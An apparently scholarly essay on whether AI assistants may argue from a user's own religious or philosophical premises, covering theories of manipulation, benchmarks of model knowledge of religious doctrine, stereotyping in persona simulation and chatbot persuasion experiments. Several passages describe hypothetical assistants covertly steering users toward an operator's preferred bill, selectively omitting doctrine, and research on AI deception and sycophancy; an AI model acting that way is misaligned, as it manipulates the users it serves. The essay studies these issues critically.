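Gaus's colleague, the virtue theorist, is in a much better position than Sky. Gaus rejected her theory but thought she had sufficient warrant for it at the level of deliberation they had reached. So when he told her that it favoured one rule of property over another, he treated her as a competent reasoner with, in his words, "her own store of warranted beliefs".

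Gaus and Ari both argue from beliefs they do not share. Gaus is excused because his colleague's belief is warranted and the conclusion follows from it. But the passage does not mention whether virtue theory also supplied grounds for the other rule. If it did, and Gaus left out those grounds because he preferred the rule he was recommending, his colleague would have had good reason to feel misled, even though everything he said was true and well supported by her theory.

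Kogelmann and Stich, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that speaking other people's political languages takes a lot of effort, so a person who does it credibly signals a willingness to cooperate. Gaus, for example, had to study virtue theory before he could argue from it. But a language model can argue from virtue theory, Islamic law and libertarianism within the same minute, so its fluency isn't evidence of anyone's goodwill.

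### Is it enough to be honest?

If convergence theorists give up the requirement of shared reasons, they need some other protection against dishonest argument. In *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* (2018), Carey proposed the Honesty Principle, under which anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal should publicly declare whether they believe it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. They may offer reasons they think flawed, as long as they say so.

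Wong sets out Carey's defence of the principle. Suppose Ada offers Ben an argument that she does not accept. She need not be treating him as unreasonable, because the burdens of judgment apply to her too and she may be wrong about the flaw she sees in the argument. Carey defined manipulation as withholding information that might lead someone to the "wrong" conclusion, or presenting information misleadingly, to get them to the "right" one. Once Ada has told Ben what she thinks of the argument, he can be on his guard, and any attempt to manipulate him is much less likely to work.

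Carey gives the example of a utilitarian professor who presents her students with the best arguments for several rival theories, which leads some of them to reject utilitarianism. Carey thinks the professor does nothing wrong, even if she is certain that utilitarianism is true, because her students expect her to present each theory at its best.

Wong replies that Ada can manipulate Ben even if she is honest with him. If she admits that she is offering a reason only because it looks good from his point of view, she still knowingly encourages him to believe something she considers false and uses him to get the outcome she wants. The professor is different because a lecture is not supposed to produce a particular outcome. But if she went into politics and encouraged other officials to hold false beliefs so that they would vote for a law that maximises utility, Wong thinks she would be manipulating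 them, even if they were happy with the law. He adds that people in politics know they are competing, so Ben may distrust Ada even when her motives are good.

Wong's objection is strongest when Ada gives Ben a new false belief. If she argues from a belief he already holds, as Gaus did, she may only leave it in place, and she may think her conclusion is true. She might strengthen his false belief by making so much depend on it, but that is less serious. Wong is right, though, that the speaker's purpose matters. A professor and a politician could give the same argument with the same disclaimer, but only the politician would be using the listener to win a vote.

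The Honesty Principle requires Ada to declare what she thinks of the reason she offers, but it does not require her to mention anything in Ben's doctrine that counts against her proposal. She could satisfy the principle by telling him that she is an atheist, then quote the three verses that support her proposal and leave out the two that count against it. Withholding those two verses to steer Ben's conclusion would still be manipulation by Carey's own definition.

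Wong is much less worried about private talk, where he thinks manipulation, if it happens, is not a serious wrong. That may be true when two friends argue over dinner, but it is harder to believe of an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, because a manipulative habit that does little harm in one conversation would recur in all the others.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Some philosophers combine these ideas, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case.

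Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Work on language models often uses a similar idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, contrasts manipulation, which often works covertly, with persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate.

On this account, a user who says she is Catholic and asks for a Catholic view of the safety net is not manipulated when she gets one. But suppose the assistant inferred her religion from a question she asked about Lent some weeks ago, and now answers a neutral question about the bill with a passage from Isaiah. She can examine the argument, but she cannot see why she was given it, and she does not know that the assistant would have given her libertarian neighbour an argument from Nozick.

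Hiddenness is a useful warning sign of manipulation but a poor definition of it, because people usually notice when someone is nagging or guilt-tripping them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may influence even buyers who know what the agent is doing. He also objects that the definition puts part of the burden on victims, who are supposed to end the manipulation by learning to spot it.

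Trickery accounts focus on the quality of the reasons. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. A speaker who openly argues from someone else's premises disguises nothing, so she is not obviously manipulative on Mills's account. Keith Dowding proposed stricter conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, under which persuaders may not appeal to reasons they do not accept. Those conditions would rule out Gaus's remark to his colleague, a result that few people would accept unless they already agreed with Quong.

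Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the manipulator must believe the reason is bad or whether it must actually be bad. The second version is easier to apply to an AI system because it doesn't require knowing what the system believes.

Klenk prefers a third account, which identifies manipulation with indifference. A manipulator tries to affect a person in some way, but does not choose his method because it will reveal reasons to her. He may not want to trick her and may simply use whatever works. Klenk's example is a website owner who lets software test several designs and automatically install the most effective one, which turns out to trap customers even though the owner never intended that. Similarly, a chatbot trained to maximise how often users end up agreeing with it might come to quote scripture at believers without anyone having decided that it should.

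Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. With a language model, an auditor could run part of this comparison by asking the same question with and without the operator's instructions and seeing which Catholic sources disappear. This would show what the instructions changed, but not whether training had already slanted the answer.

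Klenk admits that the account needs a clearer statement of what it means to reveal reasons, and that it might make all generative AI manipulative if a system that predicts text never aims to reveal them. But the account explains why purpose matters in Wong's example, and it can be applied to a system's function when nobody intended the manipulation. Klenk also warns that words alone don't show whether they are manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, and a quotation from Isaiah may likewise be manipulative or innocent.

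### Sincerity when beliefs are uncertain

Quong, Carey and Wong all ask what the speaker believes. Alf can answer that question, but it is unclear whether a language model believes anything about the Torah. Its statements about its own beliefs may only reflect its training.

Researchers have partly avoided the question of intent by looking at effects. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) counts a system as deceptive when it influences people by inducing false beliefs, whether or not it intends to, because experiments often cannot show whether misleading behaviour is strategic. *AI Deception* (2023) looks for systems that systematically cause false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. These definitions can cover innocent errors as well as lies. That would be unfair to a person accused of lying, but it matters less when the question is whether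 a user received a fair argument.

Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, distinguishes "expressive sincerity" from "discursive integrity" and argues that we should not neglect the latter when we try to improve political debate. An AI assistant's conduct in argument is easier to examine than its beliefs. Anyone can check whether it interprets an encyclical the same way whichever party the interpretation helps, and whether it withdraws a claim that a user has shown to be wrong.

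Disclosure also has to change when the speaker is an AI assistant. An atheist who argues from the Qur'an can say that she is an atheist, but if an assistant said it did not believe in God, nobody could verify that claim about its own mind. The assistant can instead say that it is explaining what follows from Islamic teaching and is not vouching for that teaching, which is true whatever it does or doesn't believe.

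An assistant's user may have more need to know who chose the conclusion. In *The Dark Knowledge Problem*, Donahue (2023) imagines an official, Addison, who uses a dowsing rod to decide where to drill a public well. Addison then gives a citizen, Brianna, a scientific argument for the same spot, and Brianna rationally accepts it. On the standard view of public justification, as Donahue describes it, Addison has not justified the decision to Brianna, because she cannot defend it to Brianna with the reasons she actually relied on. The case is similar if a bill's sponsor instructs a chatbot to support the bill and the chatbot then finds a good Catholic argument for it. The argument may be sound Catholic teaching, but the user does not know that the sponsor chose its conclusion before anyone consulted that teaching.

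Donahue does not think speakers must always reveal their grounds. In another of his cases, a government hydrologist named Cecilia correctly tells Brianna where there is water, without mentioning that she relied on computer simulations. Brianna rationally but wrongly distrusts simulations, and would have rejected the truth if she had known where it came from. Donahue concludes that public justification depends more on the speaker's civic virtue than on whether the listener would accept the full argument. This does little to justify secrecy by an assistant. Brianna has to take Cecilia's word, but Cecilia is a qualified official whose character other people can judge, whereas a user cannot judge the character of a sponsor who conceals himself by using a chatbot.

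### Four conditions that outsiders can check

These cases suggest four conditions on an argument from a user's premises. None of them requires us to know what the system believes.

| Condition | What to check | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Does the answer make clear whose premises it uses, that it does not vouch for them, and whether an operator chose the conclusion? | A sponsor's chatbot presents itself as neutral |
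| Fidelity to the doctrine | Do the sources teach what the answer attributes to them, and does the conclusion follow? | An answer presents one theologian's opinion as Church teaching |
| No known falsehood | Would easily found evidence refute any factual claim in the argument? | An answer relies on the user's mistake about the interest cap |
| No selective omission | Does the answer leave out parts of the doctrine that could change the user's mind? | An answer quotes only the verses that favour the bill |

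In the third condition, "known" means "easy to find out", so that a developer cannot excuse a false statement by saying that nobody can tell what the model knows.

Suppose a Catholic asks whether her Church's teaching supports an income for the long-term unemployed. The assistant could accurately cite solidarity, the duty to the poor and Isaiah. But Catholic teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what families and local communities can do. Pope John Paul II used this principle in the encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (1991) to criticise welfare states that deprive society of its responsibilities. A Catholic can weigh all of these ideas and still support such an income. But if the assistant left out subsidiarity, it would give her a false impression of her own tradition, even if everything it said was true.

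*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, defines conversational deception broadly enough to cover this kind of case. It rejects a narrower definition, limited to plainly false statements, because that would miss omissions, invented or exaggerated sources, and unjustified agreement with the user. A misrepresentation counts only if it is material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. The same test sensibly limits the fourth condition, since no answer can include everything. The assistant should mention subsidiarity to the Catholic user, but it can leave out an obscure medieval canonist.

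The four conditions rule out trickery and hidden influence better than they rule out pressure. An assistant might meet all four and still bring up the bill in every conversation until the user gave in. It might also suggest, perhaps truthfully, that her parish would think less of her if she opposed the bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging and peer pressure among the common forms of manipulation, and neither requires a false or incomplete argument.

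### Who asked for the argument?

What the user asked for also affects what the assistant has to include. If she wants the strongest Catholic case for the safety net, perhaps for a debate, she expects something one-sided, as Carey's students did when their professor presented each theory at its best. Leaving out subsidiarity will not mislead her as long as the assistant clearly labels the answer as one side of the case. If she asks what her Church teaches about the safety net, she expects a full account, including subsidiarity.

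Now suppose that she asks only how to apply for unemployment benefit. The assistant explains the form and adds that, as a Catholic, she ought to support a bill before parliament. She did not ask for political advice, so her request cannot explain why she got it. If she got it because the operator wants the bill to pass, this is manipulation on Klenk's account, and Wong would object that the operator is using her to get his way. Tyndal's distinction between proposing a policy and demanding that someone obey it counts in the assistant's favour, because she can ignore the suggestion. Even so, the operator has taken advantage of her need for help with a form. The bill's being good for her would not be a full defence, since manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated.

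Disclosure makes more difference for a campaign's chatbot than for a general-purpose assistant. If the chatbot carries the campaign's name, people who talk to it know they are dealing with an advocate, as they do when they read a leaflet. People go to a general-purpose assistant for help with their own purposes, and a notice that a sponsor paid for some of its political advice would not make that advice serve them.

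An assistant should be allowed to say some things the user has not requested. If she is writing to her representative and mistakenly claims that the Pope has endorsed the bill, the assistant should tell her, because she presumably wants her letter to be accurate. This correction serves her purpose, unlike an argument that the assistant starts in order to reach its operator's preferred conclusion.

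A request also justifies less when the argument is meant for someone else. Suppose she asks for a message that will persuade her Muslim neighbour to support the bill on Islamic grounds. Only she has consented, so the four conditions have to protect him as well. The assistant can draft a message that says she is not a Muslim and hopes to win his support. If she asks it to write as though she were a Muslim, it should refuse, because she would be deceiving him about what she is supposed to disclose.

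Klenk leaves open whether people can make manipulation permissible by consenting to it, as when someone chooses a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics to improve their habits. A believer might similarly ask an assistant to keep her politics in line with her Church and to hide any arguments that could weaken her resolve. She has more right to consent to manipulation about her diet than about her vote, because the laws she votes for also bind people who never agreed to the arrangement.

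## Can a language model state a user's doctrine accurately?

An assistant that argues from a user's premises must first state them accurately. On the convergence view, a misquotation of Isaiah may persuade the Christian to support the safety net, but it gives her no reason to support it, since she could find the mistake by checking her Bible. Likewise, a caricature of Nozick can't justify a law to a libertarian.

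Badano and Nuti argued that hardly anyone knows enough to reason from Islam, so a model that could do so would fill a gap. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best models answer questions about the main texts and best-known teachings of Islam and Christianity well. They are weaker on exact legal conditions, on who said what, and on which school within a religion holds a view, and they usually answer even when they lack the information. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores below probably understate what is now possible. But very few of the test questions are about politics, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about an assistant's political arguments.

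### Islamic law

Sunni law has four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which accept one another as valid but disagree on many rulings. A model can therefore state one school's ruling correctly and still give the wrong answer to a Muslim who follows another.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and jurisprudence. Overall scores ranged from 39.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, to 93.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, where guessing would give 25 per cent. On the harder task of grading hadith as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.9 per cent and GPT-5 scored 76.1 per cent. An argument that rests on a fabricated hadith is worthless to a believer, so grading errors are serious even when they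 are infrequent.

In the law questions, models sometimes gave one school's ruling when the question named another. Abdelaal and colleagues also wrote 800 questions that named no school and offered four answers, each correct in one of the four schools. Gemini 3 Flash's answers were spread almost evenly across the schools, while GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali ruling 35.6 per cent of the time. Most models' preferences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of models. Still, a Maliki who keeps getting Hanbali answers may adopt rulings that his school does not endorse.

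Multiple-choice questions only show that a model can recognise an answer. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) also used open questions, some with the source passage supplied and some to be answered from memory. Its 3,465 questions were drawn from 35 scholarly works, and other models graded the open answers against a reference. Ten systems averaged 84 out of 100 with the passage and 57 from memory. Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without looking anything up. The scores on those questions were as follows:

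| | Multiple choice | Open, with passage | Open, from memory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 88.4 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 61.1 | 76.7 |

The professors had to answer outside their own specialities, so Gemini 3 Pro's small lead over them when answering from memory does not show that it matches a specialist. The models were also overconfident. When GPT-5.1 answered the full set of questions from memory, its stated confidence was about 25 points higher than the quality of its answers.

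Scores fell further when the questions required precise knowledge of legal texts. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 items from 38 works in seven schools, three of them Shia. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65 per cent of its answers fully correct and 21.25 per cent counted as hallucinations, a category that includes every wholly wrong answer as well as partly correct answers with invented details. Without worked examples, GPT-5 correctly explained the rationale behind a rule about 83 per cent of the time, but correctly listed the conditions of a valid contract only 44 per cent of the time. A user impressed by its explanations could easily put too much trust in its lists.

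Some of the questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, required for a contract in which the buyer pays in advance. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of these false premises, and the leading models declined fewer than 4 per cent of all questions. This is a serious weakness in an assistant that reasons from a user's beliefs, because people are often wrong about their own religion.

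More refusals would only partly solve the problem. In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), an earlier test of rulings from the four Sunni schools, GPT-4o answered 46 per cent of questions correctly in English and 28 per cent in Arabic. Gemini declined to answer 90 per cent of the time and was wrong only 1 per cent of the time, according to Elmahjub and colleagues' summary. The paper treats this restraint as a strength. A believer is probably safer with a model that declines so often, but she would learn very little from it.

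Most of these questions concern worship, family law and contracts. In Abdelaal and colleagues' law section, 34 per cent of the questions are about prayer and 3 per cent are about *zakat*, the compulsory alms that a Muslim might cite in support of a safety net. Twelve questions in Elmahjub and colleagues' test come closest to applying doctrine to a new law, such as whether someone may sell a car he only intends to buy next week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten of them right without worked examples and seven with them, but twelve questions are too few for a reliable result.

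### Christian and Jewish questions

Tests on Christianity have focused more on the advice models give than on their knowledge of texts. For *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) wrote 120 scenarios, from whether the Trinity is a core belief to how to explain infant baptism to a Baptist grandmother and a Catholic boyfriend. Fourteen models responded, and three others judged their answers. Without special instructions, the 14 models averaged 87 out of 100, from 73.5 for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.3 for Claude Opus 4.7.

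Chao counted "tradition-flattening" as a separate error. Examples are answering a Catholic's question as if she were an evangelical, or blurring different views of the Eucharist into a vague agreement. General instructions about accuracy, sources and when to refer people elsewhere raised every model's score, by four points on average. Adding the user's tradition to these instructions made answers fit the user's stated preferences slightly better but did not improve the overall score. When Chao also asked the models to compare perspectives, invented claims about sources became the most common serious failure, with 54 cases in 2,198 answers. That rate is low, but a user who wants to know where her own church stands needs this kind of comparison.

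The scores may be too generous. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic and an Eastern Orthodox Christian, and they marked answers about nine points lower on average than the judges had. Chao calls this a preliminary check and no substitute for human reviewers. That caution is right, because the model's version of a Catholic, for example, may reflect a stereotype.

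Other tests measure agreement with Christianity as much as knowledge of it. *AI Christian Benchmark* (Graham, 2025), written for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, evaluated seven leading models on common questions such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?". According to IF20's summary of the results in its own *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), two platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away and three gave pluralist answers. DeepSeek's answers were the most orthodox. An assistant can explain what Christians believe about the Resurrection without affirming it, so a low mark for orthodoxy does not show that a model would misinform a Christian about her faith.

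*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) tested 20 models, and all of them scored much lower on Christian criteria than on general ones. The drop was in theological reasoning, not factual accuracy. In *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian*, Trepczyński (2025) found that even the older GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 interpreted biblical passages correctly. So models seem to have learned a good deal of Christian teaching that they don't use unless someone asks.

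Models also tend to leave religion out of their answers to everyday moral questions. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) covers 27 models and 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that American adults in a related survey expected religion to come up in 45 to 59 per cent of answers, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it in 5 to 16 per cent. Leaving religion out avoids attributing a doctrine to someone who has not mentioned one, but a believer who wants her Church's view will usually have to ask for it.

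Comparable scores for Jewish texts are hard to find. The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore (ICJS, 2026) announced in July that it was developing a benchmark on all three religions.

### Hindu and Buddhist sources, and ethical theories

There is less evidence on Hindu and Buddhist material, and much of it concerns language rather than teaching. *PaliBench* (2026) compares ten models' translations of 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture with those of three scholars. The best models' translations fell within the normal range of disagreement between human translators for more than 93 per cent of passages, but every model produced outliers, with rates from 3 to 40 per cent. *DharmaBench*, by Hashiloni, Cohen and colleagues, sets 13 classification and detection tasks on Buddhist texts in Sanskrit and Tibetan. Both benchmarks test skills that help a model quote a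 text correctly, but not whether it can tell a Buddhist what her tradition implies about a criminal law.

*ParamBench* (2025) includes graduate-level questions on comparative religion and philosophy from an Indian curriculum. The best of eight small models got 50.2 per cent in comparative religion and 37 per cent in philosophy. None had more than about four billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how the leading assistants would do. *Dhara Bench* (2026) tests a different skill, finding the right evidence in Indian texts on subjects such as Advaita, a school of Hindu philosophy.

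MoReBench is the main test of how well models handle a utilitarian's or a Kantian's doctrine. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its marking criteria. It covers five frameworks, including Kant's ethics of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics, according to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). MoReBench's creators concluded that models' moral reasoning was still limited. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes this and finds that, with better prompts, models show substantial moral knowledge and even some small ones do well.

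Both could be right, because knowing a theory is different from applying it consistently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also cites research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. A utilitarian would not want her assistant's verdict on a tax to depend on such details. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests for this by varying the prompt while keeping the underlying moral conflict the same. But its account of virtue ethics is questionable. It suggests that virtue ethics "may align more closely with emotional reasoning", whereas Aristotle gave practical wisdom the leading role. A benchmark that relies on a distorted account of a theory will reward models for reproducing the distortion.

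### Speaking for a group

Models have more trouble stating what a church's members think than what the church teaches. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compares models' answers in the voice of a group with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating them. For every group and type of question, the models' answers were less varied than people's. On race, outsiders overstated how hard life was for members of the group, and the models overstated it more.

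Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the characteristics of real survey respondents, such as education, country or politics, and had them predict the respondents' answers. The data came from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simple predictions from demographic data. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

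Models also exaggerate how closely people's opinions on different issues are linked. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that, across three American surveys, simulated people's views on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Giving the simulated people backstories, or instructing the model to be diverse, mostly added noise. Cíbik and Hardoš made a similar complaint about Rawlsian liberalism.

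Some studies find that models exaggerate differences between groups, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often simulated very similar answers for groups that differed substantially in real life. The studies use different groups and questions, and a model can exaggerate the differences people talk about most while missing others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a cruder stereotype, in which models playing Hispanic people wrote up to 10.5 per cent of their self-descriptions in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other racial groups.

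In most of this work, models imitated survey respondents rather than explaining a religion. The results give good reason to distrust a model's inference from "this user is Catholic" to "this user thinks abortion should be illegal", but they do not show that a model would misreport the catechism.

### From a label to a person

Even a perfect account of a doctrine may not match what the user believes. A libertarian might follow Nozick, or he might follow Friedrich Hayek, who accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who cannot support themselves in the market. An assistant that relies only on Nozick's theory of property could wrongly tell a follower of Hayek that his principles rule out this safety net. A Muslim may be Sunni or Shia, and may follow one of several schools of Islamic law or pay little attention to the law.

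This is a problem of principle for the convergence view, because that view starts from the individual's beliefs and values. A Catholic may accept her Church's teaching on poverty and reject its teaching on contraception. An accurate quotation from an encyclical gives her a reason only if she agrees with it or accepts the Pope's authority on the subject. The assistant therefore needs to know which Church she belongs to and how much authority she gives it.

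An assistant can't infer a user's doctrine from demographic facts. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Hu and Collier that characteristics such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Someone's religion is presumably a better guide to her religious views than her age is, but much about those views would still be uncertain.

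Models guess at users' political outlooks. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) finds that two models could reliably identify people's politics from posts on Reddit and Debate.org, even when the posts were not about politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT information about invented users without stating their politics, and its answers matched the politics this information suggested. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) finds that models gave factual answers a more conservative slant when the user seemed older and a more liberal one when the user seemed younger.

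These results concern politics, and a conservative may be a Catholic, a libertarian or neither. Religious cues can mislead too, since a question about Lent might come from a Catholic, an Anglican or an atheist cooking for a relative who observes it.

Earlier conversations give an assistant more evidence about a user's views, but also more chances to misread them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which a chatbot inferred users' political views from previous exchanges and the users rated its accuracy. One sample answer called the user's views "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making", which most people would happily accept as a description of their own. Another said there was no basis for a guess because the user had not mentioned anything political. The second answer is more useful to someone who wants an argument from her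 own premises, because it gives her a reason to state them. If an assistant stores a wrong guess about her religion, it may use the guess in later conversations without her seeing it.

### Assistants built for one faith

An assistant built for a single religion avoids some of this guesswork and can draw on a chosen library. Fanar-Sadiq, an Islamic assistant from Qatar, looks up sources before it answers. Abdelaal and colleagues gave it 81.6 per cent overall, compared with 66.0 and 54.0 per cent for two general Fanar models. The best general-purpose models still did better. Fanar-Sadiq scored 94.4 per cent on the Qur'an but graded only 47.4 per cent of hadith correctly. On Gaben and colleagues' full test, it scored 74.6 out of 100, compared with 88.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Specialisation helps, but it does not yet make up for a weaker underlying model. Fanar-Sadiq's developer, the Qatar Computing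 Research Institute, is a research body, not a religious authority, so the assistant's answers do not carry the weight of a jurist's ruling.

Sefaria, a non-denominational organisation that runs a free online library of Jewish texts, has been more explicit about authority. When it launched its Library Assistant in August, it promised that answers would always cite and link to texts in the library, and said the aim was not to "simulate rabbinic authority" (Sefaria, 2026). Under Sefaria's AI policy, the assistant does not give rulings on Jewish law or personal advice. Sefaria takes responsibility for the texts and leaves their application to rabbis, teachers and users.

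Sefaria's *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* explains how the organisation checks its chatbot, which it built on Anthropic's Claude. A script confirms that every linked source leads to a real page, which catches citations of texts that do not exist. Other models check that the chatbot responds to requests for a ruling by offering sources instead. Human experts judge whether the sources answer the question, since a genuine passage may not be relevant. Sefaria gives no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the chatbot with a general-purpose model.

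Sefaria also does not let users make the assistant speak in the voice of a particular denomination. One of its test questions tells the assistant to act as a rabbi of a particular denomination, such as Reform or Orthodox, and explain "the Jewish approach" to LGBTQ+ issues. The restriction keeps users from mistaking a model's imitation of an Orthodox rabbi for a real rabbi's answer. But an Orthodox user who wants the case for her own position has to put it together from the sources herself or ask her rabbi.

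## Do arguments from a person's own values persuade more?

If an assistant can explain Catholic social teaching accurately to a Catholic, and arguments from her own beliefs are unusually good at changing her mind, anyone who wants her vote has a strong motive to use them on her. Small experiments with written messages in the 2010s suggested that appeals to an audience's values are more persuasive. Much larger experiments with chatbots have since found that tailoring an argument to its audience adds little, and that a long list of facts works better. Far fewer experiments have tested arguments that start from a whole religion or philosophy.

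### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means presenting a political position in terms of values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed the technique, building on surveys in which American liberals cared more than conservatives about harm and fairness and less about loyalty, authority and purity.

The researchers first tested whether people fit their arguments to their audience's values without being told to. They asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded entry into a prize draw. Only 9 per cent appealed to values more typical of conservatives, while 74 per cent appealed to liberal ones. About a third contradicted conservative values. One writer told readers that their religion should play no part in the country's laws, which is a blunt version of the consensus view. Conservatives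 did no better when they wrote to persuade liberals that English should be the official language.

Feinberg and Willer then tested whether reframing works. In one experiment, 261 volunteers from a pool of university alumni each read one of three articles. The first defended same-sex marriage as a matter of fairness, because all citizens deserve equal treatment. The second appealed to loyalty and described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. The third was about the history of skiing. Readers answered six questions about same-sex marriage on a five-point scale. Conservatives who read the loyalty article scored about half a point higher than those who read about skiing, whereas the fairness article made no difference to them. Half a point is 13 per cent of the scale's range, which is a lot for an article of 280 words. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 1.02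 points, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

In another of their experiments, conservatives viewed President Obama's health care law more favourably after reading an article that said uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans than after reading one that said health care is a right. The first article appealed to purity, a value that conservatives rate highly, but it is hard to call that reasoning from a conservative outlook. A conservative who thought it over might well refuse to count disgust at sick people as a reason to support a law.

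Later experiments mostly supported moral reframing, with some exceptions. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* extended it to the 2016 presidential election, using arguments designed to weaken liberals' and conservatives' support for their own party's candidate. The evidence is weaker for effects on behaviour than for effects on survey answers. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, reports mixed evidence that they change behaviour.

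### Chatbots as persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. They covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, and a control group had no persuasive chat. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

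Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, chats of about six minutes in the American trials moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later. Television-style adverts usually have smaller effects. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the same effects might not appear in a real campaign.

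A chatbot can also change opinions when it is only supposed to inform. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss political issues with a chatbot to get information. The voters became up to five percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. So a user who asks only what her Church teaches may still come away with a changed opinion, even if nobody intended it.

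*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Does it help to know the listener?

These results concern persuasion in general, not whether arguments in the user's own terms have a special advantage. Researchers have also used "personalised" to describe different kinds of message. Suppose a chatbot is trying to persuade a 58-year-old Catholic without a degree to support a safety-net bill. It could use her demographics and point out that people her age who lose a job often struggle to find another. It could appeal to a value she has mentioned, such as loyalty, and say that a country looks after its own. Or it could argue from her doctrine and work out what solidarity and subsidiarity together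 imply for the bill. Her age and her regard for loyalty only help the chatbot choose a pitch, whereas an honest argument from her doctrine might count against the bill.

Most trials have tested demographic tailoring, and the best-known result in its favour has not held up. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. Compared with a human who lacked this information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81 per cent. Without the information, the increase was 22 per cent and not statistically significant.

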